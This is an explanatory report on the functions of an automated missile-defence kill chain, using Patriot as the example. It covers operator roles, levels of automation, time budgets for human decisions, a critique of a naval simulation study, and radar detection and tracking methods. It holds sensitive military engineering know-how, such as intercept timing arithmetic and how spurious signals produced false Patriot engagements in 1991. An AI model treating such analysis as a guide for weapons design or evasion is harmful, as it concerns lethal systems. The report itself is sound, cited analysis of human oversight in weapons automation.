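# Kill-chain functions in automated missile defence and what the operator's interface must show at each

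## What a missile-defence kill chain is and where operators stand in it

A missile-defence system uses sensors, computers and launchers to destroy incoming missiles or aircraft before they reach their targets. Its kill chain is the sequence of functions from detecting a threat to assessing whether an interceptor destroyed it. In a modern system, software performs most of these functions and a small crew supervises it from consoles. Patriot, a truck-mounted US Army system that entered service in the early 1980s, is a useful example because the Army has published a good deal about how it works and who operates it.

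Suppose a short-range ballistic missile is falling towards an airfield that a Patriot battery defends. The battery's radar, searching its sector of sky, picks up a return from a new object. As more returns arrive, the system joins them into a track, a running estimate of the object's position and motion. The track appears as a symbol on the operators' screens in the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. The object's speed and steep path fit a ballistic missile, so the computer labels it hostile and draws an ellipse around the place where it should land. An officer checks the label and the ellipse and authorises a shot.

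The computer then sends a launch command to one of the launchers, over a fibre-optic line or by radio, and an interceptor leaves its canister. The same radar now tracks both the target and the interceptor. It opens a two-way data link with the interceptor, and the computer on the ground steers the interceptor near the target. For the last part of the flight, the radar illuminates the target, and a seeker in the interceptor's nose picks up the reflected energy and relays the signal to the ground. A proximity fuse sets off the warhead, though a later interceptor, PAC-3, has to hit the target itself. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an older field manual, gives this order of events and stops at the explosion. In practice, someone still has to judge whether the threat is gone or needs a second shot.

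### Five functions, and the other names for them

The story contains five functions, and the cleanest way to tell them apart is by what goes in and what comes out.

Detection turns sensor signals, such as radar returns, into reports that something is at a certain place. Tracking combines a series of these reports into a track. A track that corresponds to no real object is called a false track. Identification uses the track and any other evidence to label what the object is and whose it is. Some of that evidence may come from IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The engagement decision depends on the labelled tracks, the places to defend, the available interceptors and the rules in force. The result is either an order to fire a particular interceptor at a particular track or a decision to hold fire. Engagement carries out an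 order to fire by launching and guiding the interceptor, and ends with a kill assessment, the judgement of whether the threat was destroyed.

Several of these functions combine more than one task. *Air and Missile Defense Operations* (U.S. Army, 2020) separates three tasks that this report groups under identification. Classification establishes the type of object, for instance that it is a cruise missile. Discrimination tells a real threat from a decoy. Identification in the narrow sense settles whether the object is friendly or hostile. An operator who sees a single coloured symbol cannot tell which of the three went wrong. The engagement decision, which the Army calls threat evaluation and weapons assignment, also includes several tasks, such as working out what the threat is aimed at, where and when it will arrive, and which launcher should deal with it.

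The vocabulary is untidy in places that matter. In the same manual "engage" is an order to attack a designated target, and a sentence later it is a physical process that begins with the launch and ends with the impact. Those are two different functions here, because a person can still withhold the order, while the launch is irreversible. The Army also gives "kill chain" a meaning of its own, the succession of commanders who can authorise an engagement. The usual name for the right those commanders hold is engagement authority. (A newer edition, U.S. Army (2025), has followed, so the 2020 wording may no longer be the official one.)

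Published lists also differ in how they order tracking and identification. The Army combines them in one step, "track/identify", while the naval list discussed below puts identification first. Both are defensible because the two functions run at the same time and each uses the other's output. An object's speed, height and heading, which the system gets by tracking it, are evidence of what it is. Once the object is identified as a ballistic missile, the tracker can predict a smooth arc instead of a turn. An error in either function can therefore cause an error in the other. If the tracks of two aircraft get swapped, their labels will be swapped too, and a wrong label can lead the tracker to predict the wrong motion.

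Two more general schemes are very common in military writing. One is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff use for targeting. The other is the American strategist John Boyd's observe, orient, decide, act, usually called the OODA loop. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2023) breaks both schemes down into the same 28 functions. The last column below groups those 28 functions under the five used here.

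| Targeting step | OODA phase | Functions listed by Johnson and colleagues | Which of the five functions they belong to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find (3) | Observe | Initial detection; battle damage detection; re-task detection | Detection, including looking again after a shot |
| Fix (7) | Observe | Define target; characterise; classify; identify; locate; validate detection; disseminate information | Mostly identification, with some detection and tracking |
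| Track (5) | Orient | Generate or update track; sort; determine urgency; assess proximity of own forces; validate target | Tracking, identification and part of the engagement decision |
| Target (6) | Decide | Nominate engagement option; prioritise; determine time available; maintain track; select attack option; verify rules of engagement | Engagement decision, apart from maintaining the track |
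| Engage (5) | Act | Issue order; attack; track weapon; confirm impact; task re-attack | The order is the end of the engagement decision; the rest is engagement |
| Assess (2) | Act | Conduct dynamic assessment; evaluate | Engagement (kill assessment) |

"Observe" covers ten functions, including all the work of identifying the object. Ranking a threat's urgency falls under "orient", though it sounds like deciding. "Maintain track" falls under "decide", and issuing the order to fire falls under "act". The claim that "the human decides" in a given system could therefore refer to any of six different jobs. These include determining the time available, which is arithmetic, and checking a shot against the rules of engagement, which is a judgement a person may have to answer for.

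The list has limits as evidence. It came from a master's project at the Naval Postgraduate School, which *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) describes at length. The team wanted separate functions that it could match with AI methods and that were general enough to cover offensive strikes as well as defence. The list is a useful checklist of what a label can hide, but it should not be read as the design of a fielded system. Johnson and colleagues stress that the functions overlap, recur and run simultaneously. Finding and fixing never stop, tracking starts afresh for every detected object, and only objects that look like threats go further. A crew may therefore have one object at the point of intercept while thirty others are still unidentified.

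### Who sits at the consoles

A Patriot battery's operators work in the engagement control station. AFCENT, the US air command for the Middle East, describes a crew of three: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of student slides from MIT, assigns identification and the engagement decision to the officer. The assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. Bertuccelli took the crew positions from a newspaper interview, but the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019), an article on the enlisted specialists who do the assistant's job, confirms that the officer authorises the launch and the enlisted soldier carries it out.

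The sources are less clear about who does the identification. Bertuccelli assigns it to the officer, while a senior tactical control assistant told AFCENT that the radar detects, identifies, classifies and tracks. Both are probably right, in that the equipment produces a label and the officer accepts or questions it. How much the officer questions it depends heavily on what the screen shows besides the label.

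The battalion's command post, which is above the batteries in the chain of command, is also a truck-mounted shelter. It has one console for a tactical director and one for the director's assistant, with a panel between them that displays the status of every battery in the battalion. According to the U.S. Army, the battalion normally has three dedicated circuits to the brigade above it for running the air battle. The first carries automatic data, the directors at the two levels use the second to discuss identification, and their assistants use the third to handle engagements. A doubt about an object's identity raised on the second circuit therefore has to reach the third before it can stop a shot.

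This layout is changing. The Watch's *Army launches sweeping overhaul to integrate air, missile and space defense* (2025) describes the Army's move to a new radar and a command system that combines data from many sensors. Operators will more often see tracks built from several sensors' data, which makes it harder to trace an error to its source.

### Supervising instead of operating

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), written for the Army Research Laboratory, describes the gun era of air defence, when crews found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. With the arrival of long-range bombers and expensive missiles, the aim became to choose the right unit to fire one or two missiles at each threat, and computers took over more and more of that choice. Patriot went further than earlier designs by moving the engagement logic from a separate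 command system into the weapon system itself.

The crew's remaining role is supervisory control, which means overseeing an automated process and intervening when needed instead of doing the task by hand. The idea comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who was working on how to control spacecraft so distant that radio delay made direct steering impractical. He proposed splitting the intelligence between people on the ground and a computer on board. A Patriot operator is only a few hundred metres from the launcher, but the structure is the same. One computer layer displays information to the operator and accepts commands, and another runs the radar and the missiles. According to Sheridan, people in such a system still plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene and learn from the result. The crew therefore has some of its influence before any threat appears, when it sets the modes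 and parameters that the software will apply.

Intervening depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator may have the first without the others. Seeing a symbol on the screen is perception, realising that it is an airliner off its usual route is understanding, and expecting it to turn back towards the airport in a minute is projection. Hawley and colleagues point out that operators still need situation awareness when the system is automated, but it can be harder to achieve because they no longer handle the data they once built it from. Bertuccelli compares Patriot crews with air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators, who also watch for long stretches and must then respond quickly and precisely. Unlike air traffic controllers, Patriot crews cannot direct the traffic they watch.

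People often describe the crew's role with two phrases. An operator is "in the loop" when the system waits for approval before firing, and "on the loop" when it fires unless the operator stops it. Bertuccelli calls these management by consent and management by exception, and they correspond to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. The phrases are handy but coarse. Sheridan's ten levels of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, are finer:

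| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator does the whole task |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions |
| 3 | Cuts the list down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the operator approves |
| 6 | Leaves a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the operator afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
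| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator |

Semi-automatic firing is level 5, and automatic firing is closest to level 6. Hawley and colleagues describe the switch between them as trading control, in Sheridan's sense. The crew hands the job over, and the difficulty is deciding when to do so and when to take it back. The computer has the same power to act at levels 7 to 9, which differ only in what the operator is told. The scale therefore measures both who acts and who is informed, so a designer can change a system's level just by changing its display.

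Describing a whole system with a single number is also misleading, because each stage of its work can have a different level of automation. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automated work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a kill chain, detection is acquisition, tracking and identification are mostly analysis, the engagement decision is choice, and engagement is execution. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode needs a person's approval to fire, but its radar detects and tracks objects automatically. The officer who approves the shot therefore relies on two stages of automatic work, and that approval protects against a false track or a wrong label only if the officer can inspect those stages.

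Parasuraman and colleagues would keep people actively involved even where full automation should, in theory, perform better. They would decide how much the software does at each stage by considering how reliable it is, what its failure would lead to, how it affects workload and situation awareness, and whether it encourages overtrust or lets skills decay. Hawley and colleagues, who are also wary of careless automation, accept that modern air defence is too fast and too complex to run without it. If the automation stays, the next question is what the interface must show the operator.

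### What an interface can do

At any function, an interface can do three separate things for the operator: show a result, show the grounds for that result and how uncertain it is, and accept a correction.

The Patriot console that Bertuccelli describes shows the result of identification by colour: green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. The crew can also see some of the grounds for it, by querying an aircraft by IFF and, if it remains unknown, calling up its flight history. But the operator has to ask for that history, and has little reason to do so when the symbol is already red. The colours also don't show how well an object met the criteria, so one that only just qualified as hostile looks the same as one that met every criterion easily. To correct an identification, the operator needs a control that changes the label itself. The console has an override within the operator's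 reach, but stopping a shot does not correct the identity that led to it. If the label stays red, the software is likely to propose the same shot again.

Correcting a track's label must also undo every later result based on it. Suppose the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. Threat evaluation uses that label to compute an impact point, the impact point raises the track's priority, and weapons assignment reserves an interceptor for it. The operator now sees a hostile symbol with a predicted impact and a launcher ready to engage it. Each step makes the mistake look more credible but adds no new evidence, because everything shown comes from the same label.

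At each of the five functions, the interface must therefore let the operator see and correct an error before the next function depends on it. A display fails if it shows that a track is doubtful but gives the operator no way to drop it. It also fails if it puts a prominent cancel button beside a symbol that gives no sign of a problem.

"Before" needs defining, because functions that run side by side have no single moment of handover. Threat evaluation may read a track's label many times a second, too often for a person to approve each reading. For most of the chain this is tolerable, since software can recompute a priority or release a reserved interceptor as soon as the label changes. But a person must correct a wrong label before a later function does something the system cannot reverse, most obviously launching an interceptor. If that leaves too little time to look at an individual track,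 people have to correct the rules earlier instead: which speeds and flight paths count as a missile's, which areas are closed to automatic fire, and which mode the battery is in when the object first appears.

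## How much time each function leaves for human judgement

An operator's correction has to take effect before the software launches an interceptor. The time available depends on how far away the radar detects the threat, how close the defender will let it come, how fast the threat and the interceptor fly, and how long the automated steps take.

### A time budget for one shot

Suppose a threat flies straight at a defended site at constant speed, and the radar and launcher stand next to the site. The time left for people is then:

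**T = (detection range − intercept range) / threat speed − intercept range / interceptor speed − machine time**

The time left for human judgement is the threat's flight time from detection to intercept, minus the interceptor's flight time and the time the machines need to do their work.

In an invented example, the radar detects the threat at 100 km, and the intercept must happen no closer than 15 km. The threat flies at 1.5 km/s and the interceptor averages 1 km/s. The software and launcher need 12 seconds in total to confirm the track, compute a firing solution and launch. The threat takes about 57 seconds to fly from 100 km to 15 km. Subtracting 15 seconds of interceptor flight and 12 seconds of machine time leaves the crew about 30 seconds to decide. If the radar detects the same threat at 200 km, the crew has about 96 seconds.

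The functions take unequal shares of this time. Operators have nothing to do during detection, but late detection leaves less time for every later function. Software does most of the tracking. Identification, the choice of target and interceptor, and permission to fire must all fit into the 30 seconds, with permission last. If the crew spends 20 seconds on a doubtful identity, the officer who authorises the shot has at most 10. An operator can start on the identity while the software is still refining the track, but only if the screen shows the unfinished track.

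If the threat flies twice as fast, at 3 km/s, the 30 seconds available for judgement shrink to about one, because the interceptor's flight time and the machine time stay the same. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, instead fix the delay before launch and calculate where the missiles meet. With detection at 56 km, a 10-second delay and both missiles at Mach 1, they meet 26 km out. Against a Mach 3 threat the distance falls to 11 km, while a Mach 3 interceptor against a Mach 1 threat raises it to 39 km. By the same method, each second of human thought in the 100 km example above brings the intercept 600 metres closer to the site.

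In a television interview from early 2024, reproduced in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper described anti-ship ballistic missiles flying at about 3,000 miles an hour, or 1.3 km/s. He said a destroyer captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot one down. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the USS Mason, said he could see them one to two minutes out. At that speed they would be roughly 80 to 160 km away, so the invented numbers are of the right order. The captain therefore has between about 8 and 25 per cent of the warning time to decide. CBS News, in its own article on the interviews, reports that crews often have only seconds to decide both whether to engage and which weapon to use. These are round numbers from interviews and were not presented as measurements, but they are the best public indication of how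 much time a person may have to decide in combat.

A designer can buy more time, at a price. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) works out that price for an extreme case, destroying an intercontinental missile while its engines are still burning. "Decision time" there means any pause after the first estimate of the missile's path. People could use the pause to rule out a spoof, identify the type of missile or resolve doubts about how well the defence is working. The study group compared no pause with a pause of 30 seconds for a hypothetical fleet of interceptors in orbit:

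| Threat | Interceptors needed with no decision time | With 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (North Korean, liquid fuel) | at least 400 | at least 500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (North Korean, solid fuel) | at least 1,600 | at least 3,600 |

The Hwasong-18 burns out much sooner than the Hwasong-15. In the group's model, an interceptor has at most 120 seconds to reach the Hwasong-18 and 220 seconds to reach the Hwasong-15, so a half-minute decision takes up a quarter of the flight time for the first and about a seventh for the second. An interceptor with less flight time covers less distance, so the defender needs more of them in orbit to keep one within reach. A defender who cannot afford the extra interceptors would have to fire almost automatically.

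### Shooting, looking and shooting again

Interceptors sometimes miss. A defender with enough time can fire one, see whether it worked, and fire another only if it did not. This is usually called shoot-look-shoot, and it requires the defender to decide on the first shot much earlier.

In the worked example, if assessing the first shot and launching the second takes 3 seconds, the first intercept must happen at least 18 seconds before the second, because the second interceptor needs another 15 seconds to reach the last acceptable intercept point at 15 km. The threat is still 42 km away 18 seconds before it reaches that point, and an interceptor needs 42 seconds to fly that far. A threat detected at 100 km reaches the 42 km point after only 39 seconds, so the crew would have to launch the first interceptor about 3 seconds before the radar detected the threat.

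| Detection range | Time for people, one shot only | Time for people, second shot in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | about 30 s | none; about 15 s short |
| 200 km | about 96 s | about 51 s |

If a person has to authorise the second shot, the 3 seconds in the middle must also cover a human decision. Each extra second spent on that decision pushes the first intercept 1.5 km further out, to a point the threat reaches one second sooner and the interceptor 1.5 seconds later. The crew therefore loses 2.5 seconds from its first decision. An officer who takes 10 seconds instead of 3 to judge the result of the first shot cuts the time for the first decision from 51 seconds to 34.

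A faster interceptor, flying at 2 km/s, makes shoot-look-shoot possible even with detection at 100 km and leaves the crew about 19 seconds. This is one reason the Defense Science Board's *Science and Technology Issues of Early Intercept Ballistic Missile Defense Feasibility* (2011) called high missile velocity "fundamental to almost everything else". The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also wanted longer-range radars so that interceptors could launch earlier.

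Checking whether the first shot hit before firing a second mainly saves interceptors. *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* (Atkinson and Kress, 2025) gives the formulas. If each interceptor independently destroys the threat with probability p, a threat that faces up to N interceptors gets through with probability (1 − p)^N, whether the defender fires them together or one after another. With p at 0.7 and N at 2, the threat gets through 9 per cent of the time. Firing both at once always uses two interceptors, but firing the second only if the first misses (shoot-look-shoot) uses 1.3 on average, because the first misses 30 per cent of the time. Atkinson and Kress cite a price of 2 to 10 million dollars per interceptor, and a battery that saves some has more left for the next attack.

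The saving from looking before firing again depends on correctly assessing whether an interceptor has hit. Atkinson and Kress assume that the defender always knows this, and the Defense Science Board found that the tactic is worthwhile only if assessment errors are very low.

Pausing to look after the first shot has a second benefit that the formulas leave out. If the target is really a friendly aircraft and the first interceptor misses, the crew may still notice the mistake during the pause, a chance they would not have if they had fired two interceptors at once.

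Often there is no time to assess one shot before firing another. Atkinson and Kress note that short-range rockets and mortar bombs may allow only one engagement. In *Shoot-Shoot-Look for an Air Defense System*, Pryluk, Shima and Golan study an alternative for a defender short of time: launching a second round before assessing the first.

### A simulation of seventeen steps

The formula treats human time as one block. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) tried to divide it up in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a master's project at the Naval Postgraduate School, like the one that produced the list of 28 functions. They asked which parts of the kill chain to hand over to software and how much time this would save.

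The team divided the chain into 17 steps. For each step, it rated the likelihood of a harmful error and the seriousness of the consequences, both from 1 to 5. A standard risk matrix converted each pair of ratings into a risk value, which determined the step's level on the ten-level scale of automation. Low-risk steps were assigned level 10 (the computer acts alone), and those in the next band were assigned level 7 (it acts, then informs the operator). Moderate-risk steps were assigned level 5 (it needs approval to act), and high-risk steps were assigned level 3 (a person chooses from a few options).

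| Step | Likelihood, consequence | Level set by risk | Raised later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | 1, 1 | 10 | |
| Make initial detection | 2, 1 | 10 | |
| Identify emerging target | 1, 2 | 10 | |
| Request further information | 1, 1 | 10 | |
| Classify target | 1, 4 | 7 | |
| Locate target | 1, 4 | 7 | |
| Validate detection | 2, 3 | 7 | |
| Update target track | 1, 3 | 10 | |
| Validate target | 1, 4 | 7 | |
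| Assess proximity of own forces | 3, 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Nominate engagement options | 1, 3 | 10 | |
| Prioritise target | 2, 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Select attack option | 4, 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Issue orders | 1, 3 | 10 | |
| Attack target | 3, 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Assess status of target | 2, 2 | 7 | Yes |
| Authorise re-attack | 3, 4 | 5 | Yes |

The ratings are the team's own judgements, and they are not always consistent. The team assigned level 10 to issuing orders, although it recommended level 7 in its written rationale. Its treatment of classification is more questionable. The team thought a wrong classification serious (4 out of 5) but very unlikely (1 out of 5), so the operator learns of the classification only after the software has acted. Classification is the step that goes wrong in the previous section's example, where the software takes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

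Jones and colleagues then simulated three engagements, each with a single threat, and ran each setting 1,000 times. The time for each step varied randomly by up to 10 per cent around its most likely value. The defence won a run if it completed its steps before the threat arrived.

| Threat | Time available | Automation | Runs won out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WZ-8 drone | 58.65 min | Level 1 (fully manual) on every step | 1,000 |
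| DF-21D missile | 9.72 min | Levels set by risk | 0 |
| DF-21D missile | 9.72 min | Six steps raised | 1,000 |
| DF-17 hypersonic missile | 1.51 min | Level 10 on every step | 835 |

At the automation levels the team considered safe, the DF-21D arrived every time while the system was still selecting an attack option. The team then raised automation on six steps: assessing the proximity of own forces, prioritising the target, selecting the attack option, attacking the target, assessing the target's status and authorising a re-attack. The average completion time fell to 8.08 minutes, and the defence never lost.

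Those six include every step that the risk rating had reserved for a person's choice or approval. After the change, all 17 steps were at level 6 or higher, where the operator has at most a brief chance to veto. Jones and colleagues still describe this scenario as keeping a human decision-maker in the loop, although by their own scale no step needs a person's approval to proceed. They conclude that beating such a threat probably requires a higher tolerance for risk.

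### Where the simulated times came from

That conclusion would matter a great deal if the times were realistic, but the team had no data on how long people take over any step, so it worked backwards from the threats. It divided the drone's 58.65 minutes by 17 and used the result, 3.45 minutes, as the time a person needs for each step. It divided the fastest missile's 1.51 minutes by 17 and used the result, 0.09 minutes, as the time a computer needs.

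The manual crew's perfect score therefore follows from the test's design. The team gave people exactly as much time per step as the drone allowed and ran two pairs of steps in parallel, which probably explains why the crew always finished early. The fully automatic score has the same weakness, because the 835 wins mostly reflect random variation around two totals that the team had set nearly equal. They are very little evidence of how fast the software would be. The team also reported that only time savings above about 97 per cent beat the fastest threat. That figure is just the ratio of the two threat times in another form, since 1.51 minutes is 97.4 per cent less than 58.65 minutes.

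For the levels in between, the team drew a curve from the slow end to the fast end and used it for all 17 steps. The team assumed that levels 1 to 3 differ only slightly in speed, so each of the two steps at level 3 took almost as long as a fully manual one. Together, these two steps used nearly 7 of the 9.72 minutes, so no crew could have passed the test, however quick it was.

A fairer test, which the simulation did not include, would automate the routine steps and measure how much time remains for the rest. If the twelve steps not reserved for people each took 0.09 minutes, they would use just over one minute in total and leave about 1.7 minutes for each of the five human judgements. The destroyer captains in the Red Sea reportedly make theirs in 15 seconds or less. On the study's figures, a crew might well have kept all five judgements and still responded in time.

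Other assumptions favour the defence. Detection and kill are certain, and a single threat flies straight at constant speed. The modelling tool could not handle several engagements at once, or a failed one. The largest omission is the interceptor's flight time. In the model, the weapon fires within a second of the order, and the defence wins if it has finished its steps when the threat arrives, even if an interceptor would still have far to fly. Adding an intercept at 15 km, at the speed the study lists for the Navy's SM-2 interceptor, reduces the 1.51 minutes (about 90 seconds) to about 73 seconds. The automatic system needs longer than that for its 17 steps and would lose most of its runs.

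Some of the threat data also look wrong. The study lists the range of the DF-21D, a medium-range missile, as 12,000 km, well beyond the American Physical Society's 5,500 km threshold for an intercontinental missile. At the listed speed of 205.8 km a minute, the simulated 9.72 minutes correspond to 2,000 km, so the team apparently calculated with a more plausible range than the one it printed.

The difference is large enough to reverse the result. With a range of 12,000 km, timing would have started when the missile entered the early-warning radar's 4,828 km range, which gives about 23 minutes. Interpolating between the team's step times puts the risk-based version at roughly 17 minutes, so it would have won.

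The success rates should therefore carry almost no weight in a decision about how much to automate. Still, when a designer assigns people to the riskiest steps and time then runs short, those steps are the slowest ones left, so they are the first that someone will want to automate. Jones and colleagues automated them, but could instead have looked for time in earlier detection, a faster interceptor or less delay in the routine steps. They recommend measuring real decision times with the people who would use the system. Without those measurements, nobody can tell which of the five judgements would have had to be automated.

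### Deadlines on the screen and decisions made in advance

Operators who have to share out 30 seconds need to know how many are left. The interface should count down to the last moment at which their action can still change the outcome, after subtracting the interceptor's flight time and any remaining machine work. A countdown to impact would mislead them. In the 100 km example, impact is 67 seconds away when the radar detects the threat, but the crew's time runs out 30 seconds after detection.

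Each threat also needs more than one countdown, because different decisions have different deadlines. With detection at 200 km, the crew must fire within 51 seconds to leave time to assess the result and fire again, and within 96 seconds to fire at all. An officer who sees only the longer deadline may wait a full minute to be sure of an identity, without realising that there is no longer time for a second attempt. Waiting may still be right, especially if the object could be an airliner, but the officer should know that it gives up that second attempt. Identification needs its own deadline, early enough to leave time for the decision to fire.

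The display should also show what the system will do when a deadline passes, because it holds fire in semi-automatic mode but shoots in automatic mode.

A countdown also puts pressure on people to act, and it can be wrong. The software calculates it from the track and the predicted path, which depends partly on how the software classifies the object. If it misclassifies an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the operator may see a false deadline as well as a false label, and rush or skip the check that would have exposed the error. The interface should therefore show the time remaining with the assumptions behind it, and update it as soon as an operator changes the label.

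In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) propose that a system defending against hypersonic weapons should wait for a person's consent except when there is almost no time. They also want the screen to set out the steps of each decision so that the operator has to engage with them. They point to an earlier display for ship-defence teams, which showed completed, current and emerging tasks as icons and spared operators much of the searching. Adding a deadline to each task would be a small change. However, this is a design proposal, and they report no trial in which such a display led to better decisions.

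When a threat first appears only a few seconds before the deadline, a better clock will not help, so the crew has to make its judgements earlier. Defense One (2025) gives the example of the destroyer USS Stockdale, which came under Houthi attack in the Red Sea. According to Vice Admiral Cooper, in the six to nine hours before the ship sailed into danger, its crew used threat analysis from a naval base at least three times to adjust its radar and tactics. Once a missile is on its way, a captain has 9 to 15 seconds, which is too short for that work.

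Some of the five judgements that the 2020 study first reserved for people are easier than others to make before an attack. A commander can rank the places to defend, which settles much of the prioritising. The crew can agree which interceptor to use against each kind of threat, and whether a miss automatically permits a second shot. These decisions become rules, and the order to fire can then be a quick check that they fit the case. The proximity of own forces is harder to judge in advance. Planners know the routes that friendly aircraft should follow, but an aircraft may be damaged, lost or late, and only current information will show where it is. When seconds are short, this is the judgement for which the crew most needs the time that planning saved on the others.

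## Detecting an object and keeping track of it

The crew's time to act starts running when the radar detects the threat. Detection is a statistical test. A radar divides the space it searches into small cells by range and direction, and often by speed. It measures some power even in empty cells, because the receiver adds noise and because the ground, sea, rain and birds send back unwanted echoes, called clutter. The software reports a detection wherever the power in a cell exceeds a threshold.

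### Where to set the threshold

A radar misses weak echoes, such as those from small or distant missiles, if its detection threshold is too high, and reports noise as objects if the threshold is too low. Designers usually fix the false-alarm probability they can tolerate, then maximise the chance of detection within that limit. *Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps* (2026) describes constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detection, the standard approach, in this way.

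CFAR commonly sets the threshold by multiplying the average power in the neighbouring cells by a constant. For pure receiver noise and a good estimate of the average, a multiple of 13.8 gives a false-alarm probability of one in a million per cell. That probability rises to one in a thousand if the multiple is halved, or if the noise in the cell is twice as strong as the estimate from its neighbours. CFAR therefore works less well over a rough sea. Sweeney, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar*, note that the method works best where clutter is even and can produce many false alarms where clutter fluctuates.

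A radar that tests 10 million cells in each scan, with a false-alarm probability of one in a million per cell, will report about 10 false detections per scan. If the software requires a second detection in the same cell on the next scan, the expected number of false confirmations falls to 0.00001. But a real object with a 0.9 chance of being detected on each scan then has only a 0.81 chance of passing the test, and confirming it takes another scan. With four-second scans, that uses 4 of the 30 seconds the crew had in the earlier 100 km example. A designer could instead require two detections in any three scans. This raises the chance of confirming a real object to 0.97 and the expected number of false confirmations to only about 0.00003, but some threats will need a third scan.

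These figures assume that every cell has the same false-alarm probability, that noise in one scan is independent of noise in the next, and that the object stays in its cell. The last assumption fails for a missile, which at 1.5 km/s covers 6 km between scans, so the software has to accept a second detection anywhere the object could have gone. If that region contains 10,000 cells, the expected number of false pairs rises from 0.00001 to 0.1 per scan. Requiring a third detection in line with the first two would remove most of those false pairs but would take another scan.

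The independence assumption caused more trouble in the 1991 Gulf War. A transmitter that stays on can pass a repeat test that random noise would fail. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, Patriot batteries detected 20 false targets between 18 and 23 January and fired 22 missiles at them, or 24 by another count. The signals came from radar aircraft, jamming pods on fighters, airport radars and communications equipment on the coalition's side. They entered through the unshielded back of the Patriot radar, and software flaws let the radar process them as targets.

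The batteries were in automatic mode at the time. The Army changed the software, put makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars and returned the decision to fire to the operators, and the department found no engagements of false targets after 23 January. *Scudbusters of Desert Storm* (Waldrep, 2016), an Army article, still describes the first firing at a false target, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 18 January, as the destruction of an Iraqi Scud missile, although Iraq did not attack the area with missiles until two days later. A false track can also lead to deaths. In 2003, one preceded a Patriot battery's fatal shot at a friendly aircraft.

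### Detectors that learn what clutter looks like

Classical detectors rely on a mathematical model of the clutter. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) explains that these detectors control the false-alarm rate less well when real clutter departs from the model. It proposes instead a neural network that learns what returns without targets look like at a particular site and flags whatever does not fit. The detector in *Radar Detection through Rectified Flow Matching* (2026) works on a similar principle and outperformed conventional methods over a wide range of signal strengths. However, its assumption about how a target changes the data may fail in highly uneven clutter, where a better detector would be most useful.

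Sweeney and colleagues trained a transformer neural network on simulated radar images of the sea and fed its detections and those of a CFAR detector into the same tracker. Across 100 simulated runs with three targets, the transformer did better at every signal strength tested, and CFAR rarely found all three targets when they were weakest. With no targets present, the two produced false tracks at about the same rate when the tracker had to estimate where new objects might appear. The transformer took 0.66 seconds to process a scan, compared with 0.27 seconds for CFAR. The targets stayed well apart and all the data were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how the transformer would perform in a crowded sky or over an unfamiliar sea.

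Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested detectors on measured radar data from unfamiliar seas. They trained eight detectors, two for each of four sea states, and ran each in 70 other conditions. Many made far more mistakes in the new conditions, but their confidence stayed high. When Zang and colleagues used a detector's average confidence to estimate its error rate, the estimate was off by an average of 32 percentage points, with good and bad conditions weighted equally. A detector could therefore be failing badly while the crew's screen showed "confidence 95 per cent".

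Their own method compares the detector's outputs with the proportion of targets and clutter in the training data. It reduced the average error to about 2 points without knowing which detections were right. It can miss faults that leave the proportions unchanged, such as when the detector overlooks as many targets as it invents. It also seems likely to give trouble during a large raid, when the true proportion of targets rises and the method could report a working detector as failing. Still, it is much better evidence of whether a detector is working than the detector's own confidence.

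### From detections to a track

Once the software has enough detections to start a track, it repeats four steps each time new measurements arrive. It predicts where the object should be now from its last estimated position and speed. It sets a region, called a gate, around the prediction and excludes measurements outside it. It selects the measurement inside the gate that belongs to the track, a step called association. Finally, it updates the track by combining that measurement with the prediction.

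Most trackers use some form of Kalman filter for the update. It weights the prediction and the measurement by their variances, which express how uncertain each is. For a single quantity such as range:

**gain = predicted variance / (predicted variance + measurement variance)**

**new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)**

**new variance = (1 − gain) × predicted variance**

Suppose the tracker predicts a range of 50,000 m with a variance of 400 (a typical error of 20 m), and the radar measures 49,970 m with a variance of 100 (a typical error of 10 m). The gain is 400/500, or 0.8, so the estimate moves 80 per cent of the way from the prediction to the measurement, to 49,976 m. The new variance is 80, which gives a typical error of about 9 m, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement. A real tracker does the same for position and velocity in three dimensions.

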